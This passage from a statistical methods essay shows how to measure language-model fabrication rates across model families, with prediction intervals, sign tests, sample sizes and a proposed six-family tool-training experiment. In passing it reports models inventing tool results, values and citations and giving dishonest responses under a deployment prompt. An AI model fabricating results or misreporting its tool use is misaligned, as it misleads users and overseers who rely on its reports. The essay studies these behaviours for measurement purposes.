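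| Effects of size and temperature | Different patterns in different programming tasks (Zheng and colleagues) | Poor |
| Effects of prompts and answer formats | Same direction in some studies, opposite directions in others | Mixed |
| The fabrication rate itself | About 1% to 78% on Roig's short-document test | Poor |

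## How many families and prompts does a study need?

A study needs about six model families to show that an effect usually goes in one direction. Predicting the fabrication rate of an untested family takes more families, and if families differ enough, no number of them will give a useful prediction. A few hundred independent prompts per model are often sufficient when fabrication is common, but adding prompts doesn't make up for testing too few families.

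### Nouns, verbs and models

Psychologists ran into this problem when they mistook results about particular words for results about all words, an error Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains it with an example. Two researchers want to know whether people handle nouns or verbs better, and each picks some of both and tests many volunteers. One finds that people do better on nouns, and the other finds the reverse. Both results are statistically significant and sound for the words tested, but across the whole language there is no difference. Testing more volunteers would make both researchers more confident without correcting their conclusions about the whole language.

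Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, false positives could occur at least ten times as often as intended.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* gives two hypothetical titles for the same brain-imaging paper, one that names the six words the volunteers saw and one that mentions only nouns and verbs. A fabrication study could similarly be titled "Llama 3.1 8B invents tool results" or "Language models invent tool results". Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample but seldom do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites that they also want to generalize over. Fabrication researchers who want to generalize across models should treat the models as a sample too.

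*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger imaginary set. Researchers can treat the models they test the same way.

### Two sources of error

The calculation is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 73% has about 1, and a rate of 27% has about −1. Like odds, log-odds can't lead to impossible rates. For model number *i*:

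observed log-odds = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *μ* is the average across all models of the kind under study, *u*ᵢ is the distance of model *i*'s true log-odds from that average, and *e*ᵢ is the sampling error from using a limited number of prompts. Statisticians call *u*ᵢ a random effect because they treat it as a draw from a distribution. If *τ* is the standard deviation of that distribution and *n* is the number of independent prompts, then roughly:

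variance of an observed log-odds = *τ*² + 1/(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Estimating *τ* requires at least two models, because the usual formula divides by the number of models minus one, which is zero for a single-model study.

Even a study of several models can fail to treat them as a sample of a larger population. Hung's regression treats countries as a sample but the four models as fixed. The *p*-values below 0.001 for the differences between models therefore show that these four differ, but not how a fifth would do.

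### Predicting a fifth model

Hung's four fabrication rates are enough for a rough prediction.

| Model | Rate (%) | Log-odds | Distance from average | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 61.2 | 0.456 | −0.529 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.3 | 0.722 | −0.263 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.5 | 1.020 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.1 | 1.742 | 0.757 | 0.574 |

The average log-odds is 0.985, which corresponds to a rate of about 73%. The squared distances from that average add up to 0.924. Dividing by three gives a variance of 0.308. The estimated standard deviation between models is the square root of that, 0.555.

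With 8,970 replies per model, the sampling error of each log-odds is about 0.02 to 0.03. It would be at most 0.05 even if the three wordings of each question always led to the same outcome. These errors are small next to 0.555, so we can ignore them in the calculation.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a prediction interval for medical research, where the "models" are clinical studies. It combines the spread between studies with the uncertainty about their average. If sampling error is negligible, *s* is the estimated standard deviation and *k* is the number of models, the interval simplifies to:

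average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

The factor *t* replaces the familiar 1.96 and is larger, because a few models give only a rough estimate of the spread. For four models, with *k* − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, it is 3.182:

0.985 ± 3.182 × 0.555 × 1.118 = 0.985 ± 1.975

The interval runs from −0.990 to 2.960. Converted back to rates, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth family is about 27% to 95%.

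Higgins and colleagues use *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, which raises *t* to 4.303 and widens the interval to about 16% to 97%. They call this a compromise, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as ad hoc. Using *k* − 2 allows for the substantial error that each study's result usually has. Hung's sampling error is tiny, so *k* − 1 seems reasonable here, but neither interval narrows the rate down much.

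By contrast, the ordinary confidence interval for Mistral Large 3 alone extends only 1 point on either side of 61.2%, or about 1.7 points if the three wordings are treated as one question. The other three models' rates all fall outside it.

### What additional families add

The next table shows how the multiplier *t* × √(1 + 1/*k*) shrinks as a study adds families. The last column assumes the same average and spread as in Hung's data.

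| Families | Multiplier | Stricter multiplier (*k* − 2) | Predicted range for a new family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | none | 0.05 to 99.99 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 15 to 98 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 27 to 95 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 33 to 94 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 36 to 93 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 42 to 91 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 1.96 | 47 to 89 |

A study of two families predicts almost nothing about a third. Adding a third and fourth family helps most, and after about six the gains are small. Even perfect knowledge of the average and the spread would leave a range of 42 points (last row), because the families themselves differ.

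The spread between models could also be much larger than Hung's four models suggest. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.555 from four models is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 2.1. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a between-model variance of 1.86 for hallucinations, or a standard deviation of 1.36, but warns that this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six models. Roig's 35 rates on short documents would fit a similar standard deviation.

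With a standard deviation of 1.36 and an average rate of 50%, six families would give a prediction interval from about 2% to 98%. Even with unlimited families, the interval would only narrow to about 6% to 94%, so the only way to find out a new model's rate would be to test it.

The same arithmetic can be used to decide how to split a limited number of queries between families and prompts. Suppose a team can run 3,000 queries and the models have Hung's average and spread. Three families with 1,000 prompts each would give a range of about 14% to 98%. Ten families with 300 prompts each would give about 41% to 91%, even after allowing for the extra sampling error from using fewer prompts per family. This comparison ignores the work of setting up each model, which can take more effort than running the queries.

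Measuring rare fabrications takes more prompts. At a rate of 1%, the sampling variance of the log-odds with 300 prompts is about 0.34, slightly more than the variance between Hung's models. If a model never fabricates, its rate of 0% has no finite log-odds, so researchers have to fit the random-effects model directly to the counts, as the *Reality Monitoring* analysis does.

### When the direction is enough

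Claims about direction need fewer families. Suppose a warning makes no difference, so that each family's fabrication rate is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. The sign test gives the probability that all *k* families move the same way, in either direction:

*p* = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ

If all the families move the same way, a study needs six to get a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, since six give 0.031 and five give 0.063. If one family goes the other way, a study needs nine, since eight out of nine gives 0.039 and seven out of eight gives 0.070.

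A study should count model families rather than individual models. All eight of Yin and colleagues' comparisons between standard and reasoning models went in the same direction. If the eight results were independent, the *p*-value would be 0.008, but they come from only four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi), and counting each family once gives 0.125.

A sign test can also be significant when many families are exceptions. If 39% of all families moved the other way, six randomly chosen families would all move in the majority direction about 5% of the time. Showing that fewer than 10% of families are exceptions would take a sample of 29 with no exceptions.

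A *t*-test can reach significance with fewer models than the sign test because it uses the size of each change. The deployment prompt that Sethi and colleagues tested raised dishonest responses by 5.52, 6.24, 15.33 and 17.49 points in four models, an average of 11.1 points, with a *p*-value of about 0.04. However, the prediction interval for a fifth model runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of 33, so the prompt could plausibly reduce dishonest responses in a fifth model. Even this interval is too narrow, because some of the models share a developer.

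Pooling models can hide differences among them. *DEPART* (2026) examines seven models in 54 languages and estimates separately for each model how performance depends on the number of tokens its tokenizer uses per word. A single pooled estimate would have averaged opposing effects toward zero. The *Reality Monitoring* analysis lets each model have its own baseline but assumes that changing the conversation memory has the same effect on all six. Its estimate that the change multiplies the odds of hallucinating by 0.17 (interval 0.12 to 0.23) therefore doesn't account for differences in how the models respond.

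### How many prompts per model?

The table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for three sample sizes. The last column gives the highest plausible true fabrication rate, in percent, when the model never fabricates in the sample.

| Independent prompts | Margin at a rate of 50% | Margin at a rate of 10% | Upper bound after no fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±8.3 | 6 |
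| 300 | ±5.7 | ±3.4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 | 0.3 |

The usual margin-of-error formula fails when a study finds no fabrications, because it gives a margin of zero. A model with true rate *p* gives *n* clean answers in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher bound, about 3.8/*n*.

Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, asked eleven models about life cycle assessment, which measures a product's environmental impact. Reviewers found no hallucinated citations from several models, and Donaldson and colleagues sensibly concluded only that these models' rates were below about 10%. But their rule of thumb, at least 1/*p* citations to test for a rate *p*, requires too few. At a true rate of 10%, ten citations would all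 be real about 35% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes 29 citations, and more if several come from the same response.

Comparing two conditions takes more prompts than measuring one rate. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time, and recommends at least 1,000. But that example assumes scores without sampling noise, such as those a researcher can sometimes calculate from token probabilities. Fabrication is usually a yes-or-no outcome, and with the noise Miller assumes elsewhere for single yes-or-no answers, detecting 3 points would take about 3,900 prompts. On the same assumptions, a study with 1,000 prompts could detect a difference of about 6 points, and one with 300 could detect about 11.

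Running both conditions on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because the difficulty of each prompt partly cancels out. The figures above already include this benefit. Asking the same question several times helps less. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

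These margins cover only the parts of the prompt that the researchers varied. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words. It was right 48.2% of the time with one wording and 76.2% with another that meant the same thing. When they kept the first wording but replaced the two words in the lists with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell to 29.6%. Each condition had 500 trials, so the usual margin was about 4 points. They conclude that such a margin is only a lower bound on the uncertainty. A study that asks 300 questions in a single template has therefore still sampled only one wording.

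### Several fields in one response

Prompts and fields are often related, and then they carry less information than their number suggests. If each response contains *m* fields and the correlation between fields in the same response is *ρ*, then:

effective sample size = number of fields / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

The 240 fields in Ali and colleagues' genome plans, six to a plan, are equivalent to 240 independent observations if *ρ* is 0, about 69 if it is 0.5 and 40 if it is 1. If there are no fabrications and *ρ* is 0.5, the Wilson upper bound is about 5%, between the bounds for independent fields and for whole plans. *ρ* can't be estimated from a result with no fabrications, because every field has the same outcome, so the safe choice is to count responses rather than fields.

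When outcomes do vary, researchers can calculate clustered standard errors, which account for how much fields in the same group err together. Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same math problems in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions.

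Hung's data are clustered by topic as well as by question. The facts come from only 18 indicators, so a margin of error calculated as if they were independent is too narrow for a claim about AI statistics in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends always reporting the number of clusters and the correlation within them, and *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does the calculations.

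### Is it fair to treat models as a sample?

Researchers choose models that are popular, recent or cheap to run, rather than drawing them at random from a complete list. Higgins and colleagues faced the same problem with clinical studies, which aren't chosen at random either. Instead of random sampling, they assume exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect any particular study to have a larger effect than another.

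This assumption fails when we know something relevant about the new model. Hung's four models have between 235 and 675 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to a model with 3 billion. The interval of 27% to 95% applies at best to another large open-weight model from a different developer.

Where exchangeability holds, we can predict how a fifth model will compare with the four measured without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The fifth model is as likely as any of the other four to have the highest rate, or the lowest, so there is a two-in-five chance that its rate falls outside the observed range of 61.2% to 85.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require measuring 39 families.

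Families also share ancestors and training text, which makes the interval too narrow when the tested models are more closely related to one another than to the new one. If the tested models' effects had a correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with the new model's, the true standard deviation would be about 1.4 times the estimate. Adding a second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 therefore helps much less than adding one with a separate history. Shared ancestors and text do little harm if the new model shares them to the same degree, because they then affect all the models alike.

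The remaining weakness is the assumption of a normal distribution, which four or six models can't confirm. Chebyshev's inequality doesn't need that assumption. It says that at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. With Hung's figures, that range is about 18% to 97%, even if we treat the estimated average and standard deviation as exact.

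*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which skewed or two-peaked distributions barely changed the intervals' average coverage. Having few studies was a bigger problem. With five studies, one method's intervals covered about 95% of the true effects on average, but that average combined a majority that were far too wide with a few that covered only 20% to 60%. A single interval such as 27% to 95% could therefore exclude many more than one in 20 new families.

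These objections mostly make predictions from a few families less certain, and none of them strengthens the case for studying only one. Applying a single model's rate to other families requires assuming that *τ* is close to zero, which the four rates in Hung's audit rule out.

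## What must a minimum multi-family evaluation include and show?

Researchers could test whether function-calling fine-tuning changes fabrication across model families. They would need six starting models from different developers and three versions of each. Each version would answer 300 items under each of three test conditions, for a total of 16,200 replies. This proposed design is not an established standard.

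Six is the smallest number of families that can pass a sign test when all of them move the same way. The models should have separate histories, so a model distilled from another wouldn't count. They should also be similar in size, say 7 to 12 billion parameters, because otherwise differences between families could be due to size. The three versions of each model are the unchanged original, one trained on a common function-calling set, and one trained on an equal amount of data without tools.

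In the no-tool condition, the model answers in free text. In the native-tool condition, it can call tools in the format its developer trained it to use. In the form condition, it has no tools and fills in a short form, and constrained decoding enforces the format. The form accepts "unknown", and a free-text field before the answer lets the model decline in its own words. All three prompts include the same sentence allowing "unknown".

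| Part of the design | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Unchanged version | The model already fabricated this often |
| Version trained without tools | Any further training would have had the same effect |
| Common function-calling set | The families differ because their developers used different tool data |
| No-tool condition | The tools or the parser caused the fabrication |
| Native-tool condition | An unfamiliar call format made the model skip its tools |
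| Form that accepts "unknown" | The format left no honest answer |
| Some answerable questions | The model avoided fabrication by refusing everything |

### Why every family needs a control

Fine-tuning can raise fabrication even when the training data is unrelated to tools. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) had Mistral-7B-Instruct summarize 240 financial texts before and after fine-tuning it on financial writing. The share of summaries with invented currency amounts rose from 5.4% to 82.5% after training on 1,000 examples.

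Li and Liu then compared two training sets of 3,500 examples each. The model fabricated in 64.6% of summaries after training on financial writing alone, and in 90.8% after training on a mix that also taught financial knowledge and calculation. By this comparison, the added content accounts for only 26 points of the mix's 85-point rise over the original model. Someone who compared the mix only with the original model would attribute the whole rise to the mix.

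Even a 26-point gap is probably too large. The model trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything. Li and Liu argue that this doesn't affect the gap, but the gap depends on the same 64.6%.

Each model family needs its own control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studied how training on bad examples makes models misbehave more widely, and paired nearly every harmful training set with a control that had the same prompts but different answers. Across 104 control versions, the average change in behavior was close to zero (−0.023 on the study's scale). But Ministral-3-14B changed by 0.275 after training on secure code, and no other control exceeded 0.090. Researchers who had run their only control on that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other models.

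A study of tool training can't simply keep the same prompts and change the answers. Without a tool, the honest answer to a request for the current temperature is that the model can't look it up, so a control of that kind would teach abstention. Ordinary requests that need no tool make a better control. The two training sets should match in the number of tokens the model learns to produce, and the training method and settings should be identical. The main result for each family is then:

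effect of tool training = fabrication rate after tool training − fabrication rate after non-tool training

### Why the tool data must be the same

Comparing models that their developers have already tuned for tool use would mix the effect of the starting model with the effect of each developer's data. Training every starting model on the same tool-use data removes the second effect. The researchers should convert that data into each model's own call format, so that they don't also teach a new format to some models and not others.

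Kovalenko and Redchych found that a model can get worse at declining if the training set lacks examples in which the offered tool looks suitable but isn't. The researchers running the evaluation should therefore fix and publish the share of such examples. Their results apply to this kind of training set, and another mix could have a different effect.

Many instruction-tuned models have probably had tool training already. The unmodified Qwen3-4B averaged 68.7 on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, 1.3 points below the best version that Kovalenko and Redchych trained. A model would probably struggle to score that high without training on function calling. Researchers should record any tool training listed on each model card and also run BFCL on the unmodified model, since the card may omit such training.

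The experiment therefore measures the effect of *additional* tool training. If a model changes little, its developer's training may already have produced most of the effect. Starting from base models would reduce this problem, but base models seldom abstain and few people use them as assistants.

### Items that reward neither guessing nor refusing

Of the 300 items, 200 would ask for facts no model could know, such as the balance of an invented bank account. The prompt would contain the answers to the other 100, such as the start date of a quoted lease. All three conditions would use the same items, but the correct response to an item would sometimes differ between conditions.

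| Items | No tool, or form | Native tools |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lookups | Abstain | Use a suitable, working tool and answer |
| 100 other lookups | Abstain | Abstain, because the tool is unsuitable or returns nothing usable |
| 100 questions answered in the prompt | Answer | Answer without the unneeded tool |

The main fabrication rate is measured in the no-tool condition, as the share of the 200 lookups in which the model invents a value or claims to have used a tool. Comparisons between conditions should use only the 100 lookups for which abstaining is always right. If a suitable tool is available and the model states a value without calling it, that also counts as a fabrication, but it should be reported in a separate rate with its own denominator.

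If yes-or-no answers are as noisy as Miller assumes, 200 lookups would give each family's effect a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. If tool training truly added 10 points in every family, all six measured effects would be positive about 90% of the time. If it added only 5 points, that would happen about 40% of the time, so an evaluation meant to detect effects that small needs more lookups.

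A model that refuses everything has a fabrication rate of 0%, so a study should report four shares for each version and condition: correct answers, fabrications, abstentions, and everything else, including unfinished replies. Reporting the last share would have revealed the endless repetition in Li and Liu's experiment. Yin and colleagues tried to reduce invented tool use with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. This lowered hallucination but made the model substantially worse at its tasks.

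### What to fix and what to report

| Fix or report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, with a checksum, download date and stored copy | A model's name can later refer to different weights |
| Numerical precision | Compression can greatly increase one model's errors and barely affect another's |
| Chat template and parser | Faults in either can look like faults in the model |
| Provider, or server software and hardware | Hosts can run the same weights differently |
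| Temperature, random seed, output limit and reasoning mode | These can change or cut off a reply |
| Training data, method and settings | Full fine-tuning and LoRA can have very different effects |
| All prompts, and the number of different wordings | One wording may suit some models better than others |
| Denominator of every rate | The same replies can yield several different rates |
| Scorer's errors in each family | A scorer can be accurate for one family and not for another |

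All the versions should run on the same server software, with the same precision and temperature. A temperature slightly above 0 is safer, because some models generate text endlessly at 0. The items should use many wordings, because *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that a prompt format's results in one model correlate only weakly with its results in another.

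The evaluation must also include a check of the scorer, even if several models agree. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, had language models label tweets by members of the US Congress as civil or uncivil. The estimated level of incivility was lower for Republicans than for Democrats with human labels, but higher with the labels from each of ten model set-ups, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. A fabrication study with a poor scorer could likewise find a difference in the same wrong direction in all six families.

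For the proposed design, two people could each label 180 randomly chosen replies per family, 20 from each combination of version and condition, for a total of 1,080 replies. The labelers shouldn't know which version wrote a reply, but they need to see what the tools returned. Gurram's reviewers lacked that information and accepted plausible fabrications.

The software-engineering guidelines recommend an agreement of at least 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also warn that people or models can agree and still be wrong. If the labels reveal that the scorer is biased, a simple correction is:

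corrected rate = scorer's rate on all replies + (people's rate − scorer's rate on the labeled sample)

Suppose the scorer flags fabrication in 30% of all replies. If it flags 32% of the labeled sample and people flag 26%, it overcounts by 6 points, so the corrected rate is 24%. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used a more elaborate correction of this kind, which brought the estimates close to those from human labels but made them less precise. Correction would also reduce precision here, so it is better to have a good scorer than to rely on a large correction.

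### Deciding in advance what each result would mean

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends registering the analysis and the limits of the intended claims before collecting data. It suggests choosing one or a few main tests and treating the rest as exploratory. Here the main test would be the effect of tool training in the no-tool condition, with one effect estimated per family.

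| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| All six effects go the same way | A general direction |
| Five go the same way, and the 95% interval for the average excludes zero | A usual direction, with exceptions |
| Neither of these, but at least one family's effect is clear by itself | A model-specific effect |
| No family's effect is clear, and the directions are mixed | No claim about direction |

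The second rule needs the interval because five out of six families isn't significant on a sign test (*p* = 0.22). For the third rule, the researchers should correct for testing six families. None of these results would support a single fabrication rate for language models in general.

The next table contains three invented data sets for model families A to F. Each number is the effect of tool training on one family's fabrication rate, in percentage points.

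| Invented data | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General direction | +6 | +9 | +31 | +12 | +24 | +14 | +16 (+6 to +26) |
| Usual direction | +20 | +14 | +23 | −10 | +17 | +20 | +14 (+1 to +27) |
| Model-specific effect | +38 | +2 | −3 | +1 | −4 | +2 | +6 (−11 to +23) |

In the first invented data set, family A might fabricate on 30% of lookups before training, 34% after non-tool training and 40% after tool training. The effect of tool training is then 6 points, but without the non-tool control the researchers would have reported 10. The effect is positive in all six families, so they could claim that this training generally raises fabrication. They couldn't predict the size of the effect in a seventh family, because the prediction interval runs from about −11 to +43 points. They also couldn't conclude from six matching results that exceptions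 are rare.

The second data set supports the claim that this training usually raises fabrication, with family D as an exception. D's interval runs from about −19 to −1, so its fall is probably more than noise. But the researchers should check D's answers to the answerable questions before calling this an improvement. If D answered 95 of those 100 questions correctly after non-tool training and only 60 after tool training, it may just have started to refuse more.

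In the third data set, researchers who tested only A would have reported that tool training raises fabrication by 38 points, and those who tested only C would have reported a slight fall. The average of 6 points doesn't describe any of the six models well. The defensible claim is that tool training greatly raised fabrication in A and had no clear effect in the other five.

Testing a second size in at least two of the families would help to interpret such a result. If a larger model from A's family also rose by about 38 points, the cause might be something the two models share, such as their developer's training data. If it didn't, the effect might be specific to one release. Even two sizes of Qwen3 responded very differently to Kovalenko and Redchych's training. Two extra models would add 5,400 replies, for a total of 21,600, but wouldn't count as extra families in the main test.

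The researchers could also repeat both kinds of training in one family with a new random seed, which would add 1,800 replies. Otherwise they can't tell how much of a difference between families comes from the random seed.

### How existing guidelines compare

Existing guidelines cover reporting well but testing across models less thoroughly. The software-engineering guidelines separate requirements, which are mostly about disclosure, from recommendations. Authors must give the exact model version, settings and date, and describe any fine-tuning. They must also say whether they assessed generalization across language models, but a single-model study could meet that requirement by saying it didn't. The guidelines recommend, but don't require, including an open-weight model for comparison.

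Behavioral scientists have GUIDE-LLM, a checklist with 14 core items, including the model's identity, settings, customization and prompts. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed version, which gives model names and access dates but notes that the names may later refer to different models. A completed checklist therefore doesn't guarantee that others can rerun the study. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces the checklist's instructions, which call for separate entries when models serve different purposes. In a fabrication study, a model that scores the replies would need its own entry.

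Timoneda and Vallejo Vera go further, arguing that comparing one or two models "will not suffice" and that researchers should choose models from several developers and in several sizes. Their own combined method uses three open-weight models, fewer than the six proposed here, but it is meant to produce the best labels for a particular set of texts. They can check those labels against human labels, a check that isn't available for a claim about untested families.

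Other questions, such as whether models keep the same order in different conditions, need more than the six models in the proposed design. If there is no true relationship, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45 with six models, compared with about 0.27 with fifteen. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) tested fifteen models and cites advice to use at least ten when measuring how well two benchmarks agree.

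### Cost and new models

Multi-family studies cost more than single-model ones, but the computing is affordable at this size. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the rental price of a suitable graphics processor at $0.50 to $1.50 an hour. If the twelve training runs and all the replies took 150 hours, which is a rough guess, the rental would cost $75 to $225. Labor would probably cost more. At one minute per reply, each of the two labelers would need 18 hours, and someone also has to write the items and get six models working properly.

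Another objection is that the models may be out of date by the time the study appears. *What Survives the Next Model?* (2026), which partly replicated work by 35 research groups, reports that providers updated their models and withdrew older ones during the study. Open weights solve part of this problem because anyone with a copy can rerun the original test, and Michaelov and colleagues recommend storing one where the license allows it. But a rerun on old weights doesn't show how a new release behaves.

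The measured rates will therefore go out of date quickly, but a direction that held in six families is more likely to last. Researchers can test whether it does by adding new releases to the same experiment. Each new starting model requires two training runs and 2,700 replies, but the items, training sets and scoring rules already exist. Researchers should recheck the scorer, because a new model may phrase its refusals differently. They should also keep some items private in case developers train on the published ones.

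The design leaves out closed models because outsiders can't train their weights. Researchers could still test them unchanged, with 900 replies per model, if the provider's interface supports all three conditions. That would show how often the models fabricate, but not how tool training affects them.

### A smaller version

A team that lacks the resources to test six families could test three in the no-tool condition only. With three versions of each model and the same 300 items, this takes 2,700 replies. The team should still include the control, because without it they couldn't separate the effect of tool data from the effect of further training, even in the models they tested.

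Three matching results aren't enough for a general claim, since the sign test gives *p* = 0.25. *A validity-guided workflow* advises treating comparisons of very few models as descriptions of those models. If each effect is clear by itself, the team could write that "training on this data raised fabrication in all three models we tested", but not that tool training raises fabrication in language models. A clear result in the opposite direction in one of the three would refute a claim that this training always raises fabrication.

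Small teams could also share the work. Two teams could each test three different families with the same items, training sets, software and scorer, then combine their results into the six-family test for the no-tool condition. They would have to agree on the decision rules before either saw its results, and both should run one model in common to check that their set-ups give similar rates.
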